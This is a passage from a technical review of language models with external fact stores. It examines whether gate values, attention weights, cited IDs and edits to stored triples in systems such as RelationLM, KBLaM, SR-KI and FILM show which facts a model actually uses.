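Liu and colleagues extracted all the triples from the training text before training began, so while the model was learning to predict a passage, its memory could already hold triples from that passage or from later ones. For example, the memory might contain the fact that Biden became Obama's running mate, because the program had extracted it from the sentence the model was about to predict.

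This can't happen during evaluation. The store then contains triples from the training articles, plus new ones that the program extracts from each segment after the model has processed it. These additions help most with news, where they lower perplexity from 21.4 to 21.0. On Wikipedia text, they lower it from 18.6 to 18.5. Liu and colleagues didn't extract triples segment by segment during training because it would have been too slow.

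They acknowledge the mismatch and consider it minor, since RelationLM still beats the model without a store. That is a fair defence of the perplexity figures, which come from evaluation, but the mismatch matters more for interpretability. If the memory often contains the coming words during training, the model may learn to copy from it. RelationLM might then follow an edited, wrong or irrelevant triple more readily than a model trained without this leak. The experiments include no version trained without the leak, so the size of this effect is unknown.

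### What extraction gets wrong and leaves out

A triple can be easy to read and still be wrong about what its source says. To measure how often this happens, Gashteovski and colleagues had two experts write down every acceptable triple for 300 sentences, and counted an extracted triple as correct only if it matched one of these exactly. The Stanford extractor, whose paper Liu and colleagues cite for their method, produced triples that were correct 11% of the time and found 16% of the facts.

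This test is too strict. When Lamarche and Langlais (2024) examined 50 of its sentences for *BenchIEFL*, a corrected version, they found that for 26 of them the original test had rejected at least one valid triple from other extractors. Even so, the Stanford program did badly compared with ClausIE, an older extractor that got 50% right on the same test.

Some triples become false because they lose a condition. One sentence in the test describes what happens *when* two water-repelling particles come very close, but a triple in the experts' own list states that they do come close. Other triples are duplicates. One sentence about Senator Mitchell's votes has 46 acceptable triples that express only four facts, and an extractor may output several versions of the same fact. In RelationLM, these copies would take up places in the memory, and correcting one would leave the others unchanged.

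Extraction also misses many facts. In *KGGen*, Mo, Yu and colleagues (2025) picked 15 facts from each of 100 articles and checked whether a language model could recover them from the extracted triples alone. The model recovered 30% of the facts from the Stanford extractor's triples and 66% from those of KGGen, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract triples and merge duplicates. In the Stanford extractor's graph, many entities were long, incoherent phrases, and words like "it" and "are" had some of the most connections.

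A store built today would have fewer false entries. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) had a language model extract triples from Wikipedia articles. A second model, which agreed with people about 80% of the time, judged that the source texts supported 91.5% of the triples. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports faults in only 2.4% of 6,014 triples, including one that reversed cause and effect. Results are worse in specialised fields. *GraphMERT* (2025) describes a medical graph for which a language model chose relations by similar wording instead of meaning and repeatedly produced the same malformed triples. These error rates don't count facts that the extractor leaves out.

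Some knowledge is hard to put into a triple. Another of Liu and colleagues' examples concerns *Independiente*, an album by the singer Ricardo Arjona. One triple records that it was number one on the Top Latin Albums chart, and another that it became number one on 22 October 2011. The original fact connects an album, a chart and a date, but a reader of the two triples can't tell which chart the date belongs to. This would matter for an album that topped two charts. A triple can also lack a date it needs. (Barack Obama, president of, United States) has no dates, and RelationLM retrieved it for a passage about the 2008 campaign, before he took office.

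### Memories that people cannot read

A readable list of a model's facts may have no effect on the model. Giordano and Razniewski describe GPTKB, which was built by prompting a language model for all its facts about one entity, then about the entities in its answers, and so on. This produced 100 million triples about 6 million entities and cost more than $10,000. People can browse the triples for facts that nobody thought to ask about, but the model doesn't use the list, so editing it doesn't change the model's output.

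The opposite case is a memory that the model uses and people can't read. A memory layer adds a large table of vectors to a model, and training adjusts these vectors along with the other weights. Engram, a recent design of this type from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses short sequences of words to find its entries. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe the process as follows. At each position, the software takes the last two and the last three tokens, for example "Princess of Wales". A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a number, converts each of them into row numbers in several tables:

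$$z_k = \varphi_k(\text{last } n \text{ tokens}), \qquad \mathbf{e}_k = \mathbf{E}_k[z_k].$$

Here $\varphi_k$ is the hash function for table $\mathbf{E}_k$, and $\mathbf{e}_k$ is the vector in row $z_k$. The model joins the vectors from all the tables, scales the result by a gate that depends on the context, and adds it to the hidden state.

This is easier to follow than RelationLM in one respect, because anyone can work out from the tokens alone exactly which rows the model reads for each word. But a row is only a list of numbers, and unrelated phrases may share it because there are far more phrases than rows. With several tables, two phrases are unlikely to share all their rows, but changing one row could still affect many phrases.

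Cheng and colleagues also have better evidence than Liu and colleagues that the model depends on its memory. When they switched Engram off in a trained model, scores on tests of factual knowledge fell to between 29% and 44% of their previous level, while reading comprehension scores fell only to between 81% and 93%. They warn that the model never trained without the memory, so the disruption may have caused part of the drop. The difference between the two kinds of test still suggests that the model relies on the tables for many facts, though it doesn't show which row holds which fact.

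### ExplicitLM: entries made of tokens

In *ExplicitLM*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to build a memory that training can shape and whose entries people can read. They gave a model a bank of one million entries, each 16 tokens long. Each layer can search the bank by narrowing the entries to 16 candidates and picking the one that best matches the current text. The layer then converts that entry's tokens back into vectors.

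By default, 20% of the entries contain curated facts from Wikipedia, which stay fixed during training. The other 80% change as the model learns, and Yu and colleagues intend them for grammar, word associations and other patterns that are hard to write down. They describe every entry as human-readable because its tokens can be converted into text, but any sequence of tokens can be converted into text, even if the result is nonsense. The curated entries are readable because people chose them. Yu and colleagues did not test whether a person could make sense of the learned entries.

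The main evidence offered for transparency is a correlation. In the model trained on the most examples, at least one layer retrieved a relevant entry for 71% of the questions the model answered correctly and 23% of those it got wrong. Yu and colleagues conclude that successful retrieval directly contributes to performance, but some questions may be easier both to match with an entry and to answer.

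Two other results are stronger. In the first, the test questions came from curated entries that Yu and colleagues had kept out of the training examples. ExplicitLM completed 80.9% of the facts correctly, compared with 56.8% for an ordinary model, so the bank probably supplied facts that the weights lacked. The ordinary model's score also shows that many of these facts can be guessed. In the second, Yu and colleagues replaced the retrieved entry in two layers with the most relevant one available, and accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points on average. This intervention shows that the choice of entry affects some answers. But they did not make an entry false and check whether the answer changed to match, which is the test their claim of an editable memory most needs.

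## What gate values and attention weights show

One can test whether a model used a stored fact by changing the fact and running the model again. That takes a new run for every fact, so designers often rely on numbers that the model computes anyway. RelationLM computes attention weights and gate values for each word it predicts. The attention weights set how much each triple contributes to a summary of the memory, and the gate values set how that summary mixes with the text. KBLaM and its successors also have attention weights, which their designers treat as a sign of which fact the model is using. These numbers describe part of the calculation, but a fact can decide the output despite a small weight or leave it unchanged despite a large one.

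### How RelationLM mixes facts with text

RelationLM feeds the words of each triple in its memory to an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one token at a time. The LSTM's final state, a vector $\mathbf{r}_p$ of 512 numbers, represents triple $p$. A transformer with 16 layers processes the passage itself and ends with a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, also of 512 numbers, for the current position. The model takes the dot product of $\mathbf{h}$ with each triple's vector and converts the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

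$$a_p = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r}_p/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{r}_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \mathbf{m} = \sum_{p} a_p\,\mathbf{r}_p.$$

Here $d$ is 512. The sums run over all the triples in memory, which holds at most 300 on WikiText-103 and 400 or 800 on the two other training texts. The vector $\mathbf{m}$ is a weighted average of the triples. If (Obama, born in, Hawaii) has a weight of 0.6, it makes up 60% of that average.

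The gate then mixes this average with the text:

$$\mathbf{g} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_g[\mathbf{h},\mathbf{m}]), \qquad \mathbf{z} = \mathbf{g}\odot\mathbf{h} + (1-\mathbf{g})\odot\mathbf{m}.$$

The square brackets join the two vectors end to end. The learned matrix $\mathbf{W}_g$ turns the result into 512 numbers, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes each of them into the range from 0 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, so each of a word's 512 gate values mixes one element of $\mathbf{h}$ with the matching element of $\mathbf{m}$. A high gate value means the model relies more on the text. For example, a value of 0.9 takes nine tenths from the text and one tenth from the store.

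Every word $w$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $\mathbf{e}_w$, and the word's score is the dot product of $\mathbf{e}_w$ and $\mathbf{z}$. The model turns these scores into probabilities. Because the score is a plain sum, it splits exactly into a part from the text and a part from each triple:

$$\text{score}(w) = \mathbf{e}_w\cdot(\mathbf{g}\odot\mathbf{h}) + \sum_p a_p\;\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\big((1-\mathbf{g})\odot\mathbf{r}_p\big).$$

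Anyone with the trained model could use this formula to list how many points each triple added to "Hawaii" or "Kenya". Liu and colleagues report neither this list nor the attention weights for individual triples. Even the full list wouldn't show exactly what the model would do without a given triple. The attention weights must add up to 1, so removing one triple raises the weights of the others. Removing it also changes $\mathbf{m}$, which shifts the gate.

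### What a gap of 0.05 supports

Liu and colleagues plotted the gate values and found that most were near 0.9. The average was 0.87 for words in names and 0.92 for other words. The store's share is 1 minus the gate value, so it averaged 0.13 for names and 0.08 for other words. This difference of 0.05 means the store gets about 60% more weight on names. The evaluation texts contain tens of thousands of words of each kind, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

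We can't tell from the averages why gate values are lower on names. Names are harder to predict than other words, so the gate may give more weight to the memory whenever the next word is hard to predict from the text, whether or not the memory holds a relevant fact. One could test this by comparing names for which the memory contains the right fact with equally difficult names for which it doesn't. The averages also don't show how much the values vary. Many names may have higher gate values than many ordinary words, and a single word may have high values in some elements and low values in others.

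Only one figure shows gate values within a single passage, a heatmap labeled as cherry-picked. The values are lower at the names "Aberdeen" and "Alec Flett". Liu and colleagues plotted 100 of the 512 elements, chosen at random, to keep the heatmap readable. It illustrates the pattern in the averages but adds almost no evidence for it.

### Where the store improves predictions

A model may weight the store more heavily when predicting names even if the store doesn't improve those predictions more than others. Liu and colleagues checked this by computing perplexity separately for names and for other words on WikiText-103 and on WMT19, a collection of English news articles. They concluded that the store is particularly useful for names. Whether their figures support this depends on how one measures the improvement.

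| Test text | Words | Perplexity without store | Perplexity with store | Drop in points | Gain in log terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Names | 52.3 | 50.9 | 1.4 | 0.027 |
| WikiText-103 | Other words | 13.8 | 13.4 | 0.4 | 0.029 |
| WMT19 | Names | 77.0 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 0.052 |
| WMT19 | Other words | 14.4 | 14.3 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

Perplexity is an exponential, so the same improvement looks larger where perplexity is already high. Taking logarithms removes this effect. The figure of 0.027 is $\ln(52.3/50.9)$, the average rise in the log-probability of the right word, so this probability typically rose by about 2.7%.

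On Wikipedia text, the drops of 1.4 points for names and 0.4 for other words amount to nearly the same improvement per word. The published figures are rounded too heavily to show which is larger. Since most words are not names, most of the total gain again comes from other words. The news articles support the original conclusion much better, since each name there gains several times as much as each other word.

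Liu and colleagues don't state which text their gate averages come from. If it was Wikipedia text, RelationLM gave the store 60% more weight on names than on other words, but the store helped about as much per word on both. The gate value would then be a poor guide to where the store helps on average, let alone to its role in a particular sentence.

### How a tenth of the weight can decide the answer

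A gate value sets what fraction of each vector goes into the mix. How much the mix changes also depends on the vectors' contents. Suppose all 512 gate values are 0.9 and the model has to choose between "Hawaii" and "Kenya" after "Obama was born in". The scores below are invented.

| | Hawaii | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the text alone | 3 | 1 |
| Score from the store alone | 0 | 30 |
| Mixed score | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 |

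If Hawaii and Kenya were the only two words, the text alone would give Hawaii a probability of 88%, but the mixture would give Kenya 77%. Someone who looked only at the gate would conclude that the answer came from the text, even though an entry in the store had changed it from Hawaii to Kenya.

The store changes the answer whenever its score margin for the other word is more than $g/(1-g)$ times the text's margin. With $g = 0.9$ that factor is 9, and here the store scores Kenya 30 points above Hawaii while the text scores Hawaii 2 points above Kenya, a ratio of 15. At the average for names, 0.87, a ratio of about 6.7 is enough. A store can also have half the weight and leave the answer unchanged. With $g = 0.5$ and a store that gives both words a score of 10, the mixed scores are 6.5 for Hawaii and 5.5 for Kenya, so Hawaii still wins.

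How often RelationLM behaves like either case is unknown. Each number in an LSTM's output lies between −1 and 1, and the transformer's hidden state has no such limit, so the store's influence may usually be smaller than its share of the mix. Still, the store noticeably affects the writing. Liu and colleagues had five annotators, who didn't know which model had written which text, compare continuations of 1,000 passages. By majority vote, they judged RelationLM's text more coherent in 612 cases and the text of the model without a store more coherent in 388. This comparison measures the effect of the whole design, including its training, and the result can't be traced to individual facts.

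Gates in other designs can mean something else. *Facts as Experts* also learns a mixing weight, but the knowledge graph completion model in *Beyond Prefixes* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) learns a single gate per layer, which is the same for every word. This gate is meant to keep training stable, and it starts at zero so that the model takes in the graph gradually. The model also compresses the facts around an entity into 32 vectors before the language model receives them, so an attention weight on one of these vectors doesn't correspond to any single triple.

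### KBLaM: the store inside the attention layers

RelationLM adds its store after the last layer. KBLaM (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) adds its own to the attention layers of an existing chat model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, whose weights stay fixed. A separate encoder turns each triple into a key vector, which represents a phrase such as "The description of Posh Poodle", and a value vector, which represents the description itself. Small trained matrices, called adapters, convert both vectors into the form that each attention layer uses.

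An ordinary attention layer gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors of the tokens up to that point. KBLaM includes the $M$ triples in the same average:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_n = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{w}_{n,j}}\,\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_j + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{w_{n,i}}\,\mathbf{v}_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde{w}_{n,j}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{w_{n,i}}}.$$

Here $\tilde{w}_{n,j}$ measures how well token $n$ matches the key of triple $j$, and $w_{n,i}$ does the same for an earlier token $i$. This is called "rectangular attention" because tokens can draw on triples that can't draw on each other, which makes the table of weights a rectangle. As a result, computation grows only in proportion to the number of triples, and changing a triple requires recomputing only that triple's own vectors.

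In *AtlasKV*, a later design of the same kind, Huang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) rewrite this formula in a way that brings out its similarity to RelationLM's gate:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}}_n = \lambda\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{store}} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tilde{w}_{n,j}}}{\sum_j e^{\tilde{w}_{n,j}} + \sum_i e^{w_{n,i}}}.$$

The two barred vectors are the weighted averages over the store and over the text. The number $1-\lambda$ has the same role as $g$, so, as in the Hawaii example, a triple with a small weight and a large value vector can contribute more than one with a large weight.

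$\lambda$ may not match the store's actual contribution for two other reasons. First, after the first layer that uses the store, the vectors for the text already contain information from it, so later layers can pass on stored facts while giving all their weight to the text. RelationLM avoids this by adding its store at the end. Second, Wang and colleagues multiply the store's side of the formula by $100/M$ when the model runs, to keep a large store from outweighing the question. With 10,000 triples, this cuts each one's contribution by a factor of 100 before the layer computes the final weights, so the balance between store and text partly reflects a setting that people chose.

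### Reading the top-weighted fact

Wang and colleagues call KBLaM's attention weights highly interpretable and suggest using the triples with the highest weights as supporting evidence for an answer. They tested this by asking questions about a known triple, averaging the weights over all 32 attention heads of one layer, and checking whether the right triple came first or among the first five. (An attention head is one of several sets of weights that a layer computes side by side.)

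They tested the model mainly on invented facts, which Llama couldn't already have in its weights. A GPT model made up names and gave them unrelated descriptions, so that "Posh Poodle", for example, is a line of organic teas. Llama fails on such questions without the store. With the store, the right triple had the highest attention weight most of the time. The results were worse on facts extracted from the emails of the energy company Enron. Those facts look quite different from the invented ones used in training.

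Finding the right triple in the invented data is fairly easy because the question contains the exact name. BM25, a standard keyword search, ranked the right triple in its top five about as often as KBLaM did, and its performance dropped less on the Enron facts. KBLaM did better than BM25 when a question used a different name for the same thing, such as "Euler's Building" for "Euler's Edifice".

All these results come from the 15th attention layer. In other layers, Wang and colleagues found that the weights picked out the right triple less accurately. In early layers, the vectors for different triples were also very similar. When they added the store only at every tenth layer, the model never refused questions that the store couldn't answer. They suspect that in early layers the triples work as a general instruction on how to use the store. If so, part of the store's influence doesn't come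 from any particular fact, and a list of top-weighted triples leaves it out.

A correct match can still lead to a wrong answer. KBLaM compresses the text of each value into a fixed number of elements, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may fail to reproduce exact names or numbers. A person could see a high weight on a correct birth date in the store and still get a slightly different date from the model.

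### From ten triples to forty thousand

Attention becomes a worse pointer as the store grows. Huang and colleagues measured how often the right triple had the highest weight at the 15th layer on the Enron facts:

| Model | 10 triples | 100 triples | 1,000 triples | 10,000 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBLaM | 90.0% | 50.9% | 25.5% | 7.3% |
| AtlasKV, all triples available | 100% | 76.4% | 56.4% | 27.3% |
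| AtlasKV, with pruning | 100% | 67.3% | 41.8% | 21.8% |

Nearly all the percentages for larger stores are multiples of 1/55, so each was probably measured on about 55 questions, and small differences mean little. AtlasKV's advantage comes mainly from its training data. KBLaM was trained on questions about only three properties (description, objectives and purpose), while AtlasKV was trained on a graph with many kinds of relations. The encoder also matters, since KBLaM with a larger one reached 20.7% at 10,000 triples, about the same as the 19.0% for AtlasKV with pruning.

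Pruning saves memory by grouping similar triples, searching the groups first and keeping at most 16 triples. It lowers accuracy, sometimes by a lot. On facts from another test graph, accuracy with 10,000 triples fell from 47.3% to 16.4%. But pruning also gives firmer evidence than a low weight does, because a triple dropped at some layer contributes nothing there, while one with a weight of 0.01 still contributes something.

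Yu, Huang and Liu (2025), in *SR-KI*, trained the attention weights to point to the correct entry. To find the layer where the store matters most, they first took 100 questions and put the correct entries into one layer at a time, with random wrong entries in all the others. Their model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, answered best when the correct entries were in the 25th layer. This intervention is a better reason for choosing a layer than tidy-looking weights.

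They then added a penalty at that layer to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log\frac{\exp(\bar{A}_j/T)}{\sum_{i\in N_j}\exp(\bar{A}_i/T)}.$$

Here $\bar{A}_i$ is the attention score of entry $i$, averaged over the tokens of the text, and $J$ is the number of correct entries. The set $N_j$ contains correct entry $j$ and the wrong entries with the highest scores. The penalty shrinks as the correct entry's score rises relative to those of the wrong entries, and a small $T$ of 0.05 magnifies the differences between the scores.

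In SR-KI, the model also has to cite the source of its answer. Each fact has a second entry that gives it a random capital letter as an ID, and the model has to write both the answer and the ID. The next table shows how often the right entries had the highest attention scores and how often the model wrote the right ID.

| Entries in the store | KBLaM: right entries on top | KBLaM: right ID | SR-KI: right entries on top | SR-KI: right ID |
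|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 78% | 94% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 87% | 78% |
| 40,000 | out of memory | out of memory | 80% | 69% |

With 1,000 entries in its store, KBLaM named the right source 78% of the time, but the right entries had the highest attention weights at the inspected layer only 5% of the time. The source IDs were random, so the model must have got most of them from the store. It may have retrieved them at another layer, or through a few heads or tokens whose weights are hidden by averaging. Someone who took the top-weighted entries at the inspected layer to be the source would nearly always have been wrong.

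Training rewarded SR-KI for putting weight on the correct entry, so its high scores alone don't show that later layers use those weights. SR-KI keeps the 100 entries with the highest scores at the 25th layer and gives only those to the layers above. An ablation suggests that the later layers do use this selection. When Yu, Huang and Liu let each later layer select its own entries instead, the rate of correct IDs with 10,000 entries fell from 78% to 50%. The choice of the 100 entries therefore affects the output, but the experiment doesn't show which of them produced a given answer.

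### Cited sources

An ID that the model writes next to its answer is easier to check than a hidden weight because it is part of the output. But it shows only where the fact can be found, and the model may have taken the answer from somewhere else. In SR-KI, the fact and its ID are separate entries. The facts come from Wikidata, and Qwen probably knows many of them already. It could answer "Hawaii" from its weights, look up the ID of the matching entry, and cite that entry correctly without having taken the fact from the store.

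In practice, a model can answer correctly but cite the wrong source. Yu, Huang and Liu also gave Qwen 100 entries as ordinary text in its prompt. Its answers were almost identical to the correct ones, with an average similarity score of 0.985 out of 1, but it gave the right ID only 67% of the time. It got 86% of the IDs right on questions about a single entity and 43% on questions about two properties of the same entity. SR-KI's training largely fixed this mismatch when the store was small, but a correct ID still doesn't prove where the answer came from. Testing that would require replacing the fact while leaving its ID in place.

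### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers debated what attention weights explain well before anyone used attention over stores of triples. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts or answer questions using LSTMs and a single attention layer over the words. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the highly weighted words should also matter by other measures, and different weights should give a different prediction.

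Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not reliably agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights could give practically the same prediction. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, which measures how much the prediction responds to a small change in a word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the task. Agreement was similarly weak when they measured importance by leaving out one word at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. In one negative film review, the model put most weight on "waste", but they found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction practically the same.

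Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. They argued that a trained part of the model computes the weights from the text, so replacing them by hand, separately for each text, creates a model that nobody has trained. They also argued that attention can provide one explanation among several, so finding an alternative doesn't refute it.

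To support this, they forced the model to weight all words equally, which hardly hurt it on some tasks. When it sorted news stories into world and business, its score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Such tasks can't settle the dispute because, as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On other tasks, they gave the learned weights to a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the learned ones. They also trained another model to make the same predictions as the original with weights as different as possible from the original's. The simpler model scored only 0.503 with those weights.

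Both sides were largely right. The learned weights contain real information about which words tend to be useful for a task, but the word with the highest weight isn't necessarily the cause of a particular prediction, and for a store of facts the cause is what matters. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to measure how much each input mattered, since saliency methods, such as those based on gradients, exist for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, considers the debate unlikely to end soon.

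Attention weights are in one respect easier to interpret over stores of triples than in the LSTMs of 2019. In an LSTM, the vector at "waste" also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on that word alone. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement, with averages between 0.48 and 0.84, in simple models that encode each word separately. RelationLM and KBLaM also encode each triple separately, so a weight on a triple's vector applies to that triple alone. But if the store contains several versions of the same fact, the model can divide the weight among them, and each looks unimportant even if together they decide the answer.

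*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a current type of model on prompts that told it not to use a certain word, and found no link between attention and success. In the cases where most failures occurred, the banned word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model went on to use it and 0.012 when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. According to the paper, attention indicates where information can flow but doesn't directly show whether the model uses it.

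### Removing the fact with the highest weight

A direct test of the weights would be to remove the highest-weighted fact and run the model again. Let $S$ be the store and $p$ the fact. The effect of the fact on an answer is

$$E_p = \log P(\text{answer}\mid S) - \log P(\text{answer}\mid S \text{ without } p).$$

If attention weights reflect how much each fact influences the answer, removing the fact with the highest weight should lower the answer's probability much more than removing another retrieved fact at random. Across thousands of answers, facts with higher weights should also have larger effects. Gate values could be tested similarly, by checking whether emptying the memory changes the prediction more where the gate favours the store. KBLaM suits these tests because removing a triple leaves the other triples' keys and values unchanged. The experimenter would have to keep the $100/M$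 setting fixed and remove all copies of a fact together.

Removing an entry can fail to reveal that the model was using it. If (Obama, born in, Hawaii) is removed and the model still writes "Hawaii", it may have ignored the entry, or it may have used the entry and then fallen back on its parameters. Replacing "Hawaii" with "Kenya" in the entry helps distinguish these cases, because a model that was following the entry should now write "Kenya". Liu and colleagues made this swap in RelationLM but didn't report how much weight the triple had before or after. Whether that weight would have predicted the change in the answer remains untested.

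## Adding and overwriting facts in the store

Editing the stored facts gives better evidence than reading a gate value or an attention weight, because it changes one thing and shows what happens to the output. Designers of several models have tried this, and had more success adding facts a model had never seen than overwriting facts its weights also held. They rarely checked whether an edit also changed conclusions that follow from the edited fact.

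### From Hawaii to Kenya to Paris

Liu and colleagues gave RelationLM the triple (Obama, born in, Hawaii), along with other triples about Obama, and had it continue "Obama was born in". They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The model generated "Obama was born in and raised in Hawaii." When they replaced Hawaii with Kenya in the triple, it generated "Obama was born in Kenya and was the first African-American president." With Paris, it generated "Obama was born in Paris, France."

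Greedy decoding is deterministic and only the triple changed, so the triple caused the difference. The edit to Paris is more convincing than the edit to Kenya because hardly any text says that Obama was born in Paris. The weights may already have linked Obama to Kenya, since his father was Kenyan and a false rumour placed his own birth there.

The test doesn't show how strong the effect is, because it uses greedy decoding and Liu and colleagues don't report the probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it produces the same sentence whether "Kenya" has a probability of 0.9 or only 0.2, as long as every other token's is lower. The difference would matter in the many products that pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

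The RelationLM experiment involved editing only one fact, so the paper doesn't report a success rate. Editing 1,000 randomly chosen facts would have made it possible to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points. The triple and the prompt also both contain the words "born in", and RelationLM may have relied on that match. A reworded prompt, such as "Obama's birthplace is", would have tested this.

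RelationLM averages all the triples in its memory for every word it predicts, so changing one triple slightly changes the calculation for every other word. The effect is probably small for most words, but nobody checked whether the model still got unrelated facts right, such as Michelle Obama's birthplace.

Liu and colleagues point out that a prompt can also serve as an intervention on an ordinary model, which raises the question of what the store adds. They could have tested this by putting the words "Obama, born in, Kenya" in front of the prompt and running the comparison model that has no store. If that model had also written "Kenya", the experiment would show only that language models follow what they have just read. Liu and colleagues reasonably object that it is hard to choose the right prompt for each application, but RelationLM has a similar difficulty because its retrieval program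 has to choose the right triples. In this test, the experimenters supplied them.

### Why KGLM follows an edited date

Three years earlier, in *Barack's Wife Hillary*, Logan and colleagues had changed Obama's birth date in the knowledge graph used by their model, KGLM. The model's three most likely tokens changed to match. This was again a single example, but KGLM's design explains why the edit worked.

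Before each token, KGLM predicts whether to mention an entity related to one already in the text. If so, it picks the earlier entity and one of its relations, then looks up the related entity in the graph. The model can then copy a token from that entity's name. All dates share a single vector in KGLM, so the model has to get the wording of a specific date from the graph. If someone changes a birth date in the graph, the model can copy the new date as easily as the old one once it has picked the "birth date" relation.

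An edit to a store changes the output only when the model uses the edited entry, and KGLM may pick a different relation. Given "Paris Hilton was born in", it continued with "1981", her year of birth. This is correct, but changing her birthplace in the graph would not have changed that first token. KGLM named the right spouse for only 2% of people even when it was given the person the sentence was about, so most edits to spouses would probably have no visible effect either.

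### Keys, values and the null fact

Verga and colleagues were the first of these groups to measure edits on thousands of questions. They called their model Facts as Experts in 2020. *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2021) renamed it FILM ("Fact Injected Language Model") and revised some of the results.

FILM fills a gap in a text with an entity, as in "Charles Darwin was born in [blank]". Its fact memory groups triples that share a head and a relation. The pair (Charles Darwin, born in) is the key, and the set of matching tails, here just the United Kingdom, is the value. The model builds the vector for each key from the vectors of its parts:

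$$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{W}_a^{\top}[\mathbf{s};\mathbf{r}],$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ represents the head entity, $\mathbf{r}$ the relation, and $\mathbf{W}_a$ is a matrix learned in training. A new triple therefore needs no training as long as the model already has vectors for both entities and the relation. This is a real restriction. One of the uses that Verga and colleagues suggest is adding facts about a product that hasn't come out yet, but FILM draws its entities from a fixed list, and a new product wouldn't have a vector.

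To fill the gap, FILM turns the surrounding text into a query vector, compares it with all the keys and retrieves the values of the best matches. The memory also contains a "null" fact with an empty value. During training, whenever the memory held no triple that linked an entity in the text to the answer, the model learned to pick the null fact. The probability that it gives to the null fact, $\lambda$, then sets the mix:

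$$\mathbf{q} = \lambda\,\mathbf{c} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{f}, \qquad \lambda = P(\text{null}).$$

The vector $\mathbf{c}$ represents the model's answer based on the text and its weights, and $\mathbf{f}$ represents the answer based on the retrieved facts. FILM outputs the entity whose vector has the highest dot product with $\mathbf{q}$.

A high $\lambda$ favours the text, as does a high gate value in RelationLM, but $\lambda$ is easier to interpret because FILM was explicitly trained to use it to indicate that the store has no suitable fact. RelationLM learned its gate only as a by-product of predicting words. Neither value shows which source determined the answer.

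### Adding facts about unfamiliar pairs

To test whether FILM can use a new fact, Verga and colleagues first had to make sure that it hadn't already learned the fact. For each question in FreebaseQA and WebQuestionsSP, they paired the entity in the question with the entity in the answer. They then removed every passage in the Wikipedia pre-training text that mentioned both entities in a pair, and every triple in the store that contained both. They also dropped training questions that shared an answer with a test question, because 75% of the answers in the FreebaseQA test set also appeared in the training set.

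They tested the model in this state, then added the missing triples to the store and tested it again without further training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. FILM extends EaE, an earlier model that has vectors for entities but no store of facts.

| Questions | Model | Nothing about the pairs removed | Pairs removed from text and store | Triples added to the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
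| FreebaseQA | FILM | 56.5 | 38.7 | 48.0 |
| FreebaseQA | EaE | 45.8 | 28.6 | – |
| WebQuestionsSP | FILM | 40.7 | 32.3 | 39.2 |
| WebQuestionsSP | EaE | 30.9 | 29.4 | – |

The 2020 and 2021 papers give the same figures for FILM. Adding the triples raised accuracy by 9.3 points on FreebaseQA and 6.9 on WebQuestionsSP. This restored about half of the accuracy FILM had lost on FreebaseQA and four fifths on WebQuestionsSP. The added triples were unlikely to restore all of it, because the model had also lost the Wikipedia passages.

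These gains understate the effect of the added facts, because the store was built from Wikidata and its triples supply answers to only about 61% of the test questions in FreebaseQA and 51% of those in WebQuestionsSP. If the whole gain came from those questions, accuracy on them rose by about 15 and 13 points. This is good evidence that the model uses added facts, since the result covers thousands of questions and the model had not been trained on the two entities in each fact together. But adding a fact gives far from perfect control over the answer, as many questions stayed wrong even with the right triple in the store.

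Verga and colleagues write that FILM and EaE perform about equally well once the pairs are removed, but their table still shows FILM ten points ahead of EaE on FreebaseQA. FILM's other triples may help it narrow down the answer. For example, a question about a film's director might become easier if the store lists other people who worked on the film.

### Overwriting: from 30% to 70%

Verga and colleagues then tested the harder case, in which the new fact contradicts what the model learned. They replaced the answer to every FreebaseQA test question with a plausible alternative. The new answer had to be an entity that was already the tail of a suitable relation and shared at least three Wikipedia categories with the old answer. For example, a birthplace would be replaced with a broadly similar place. They changed the store to match and counted how often the model gave the new answer.

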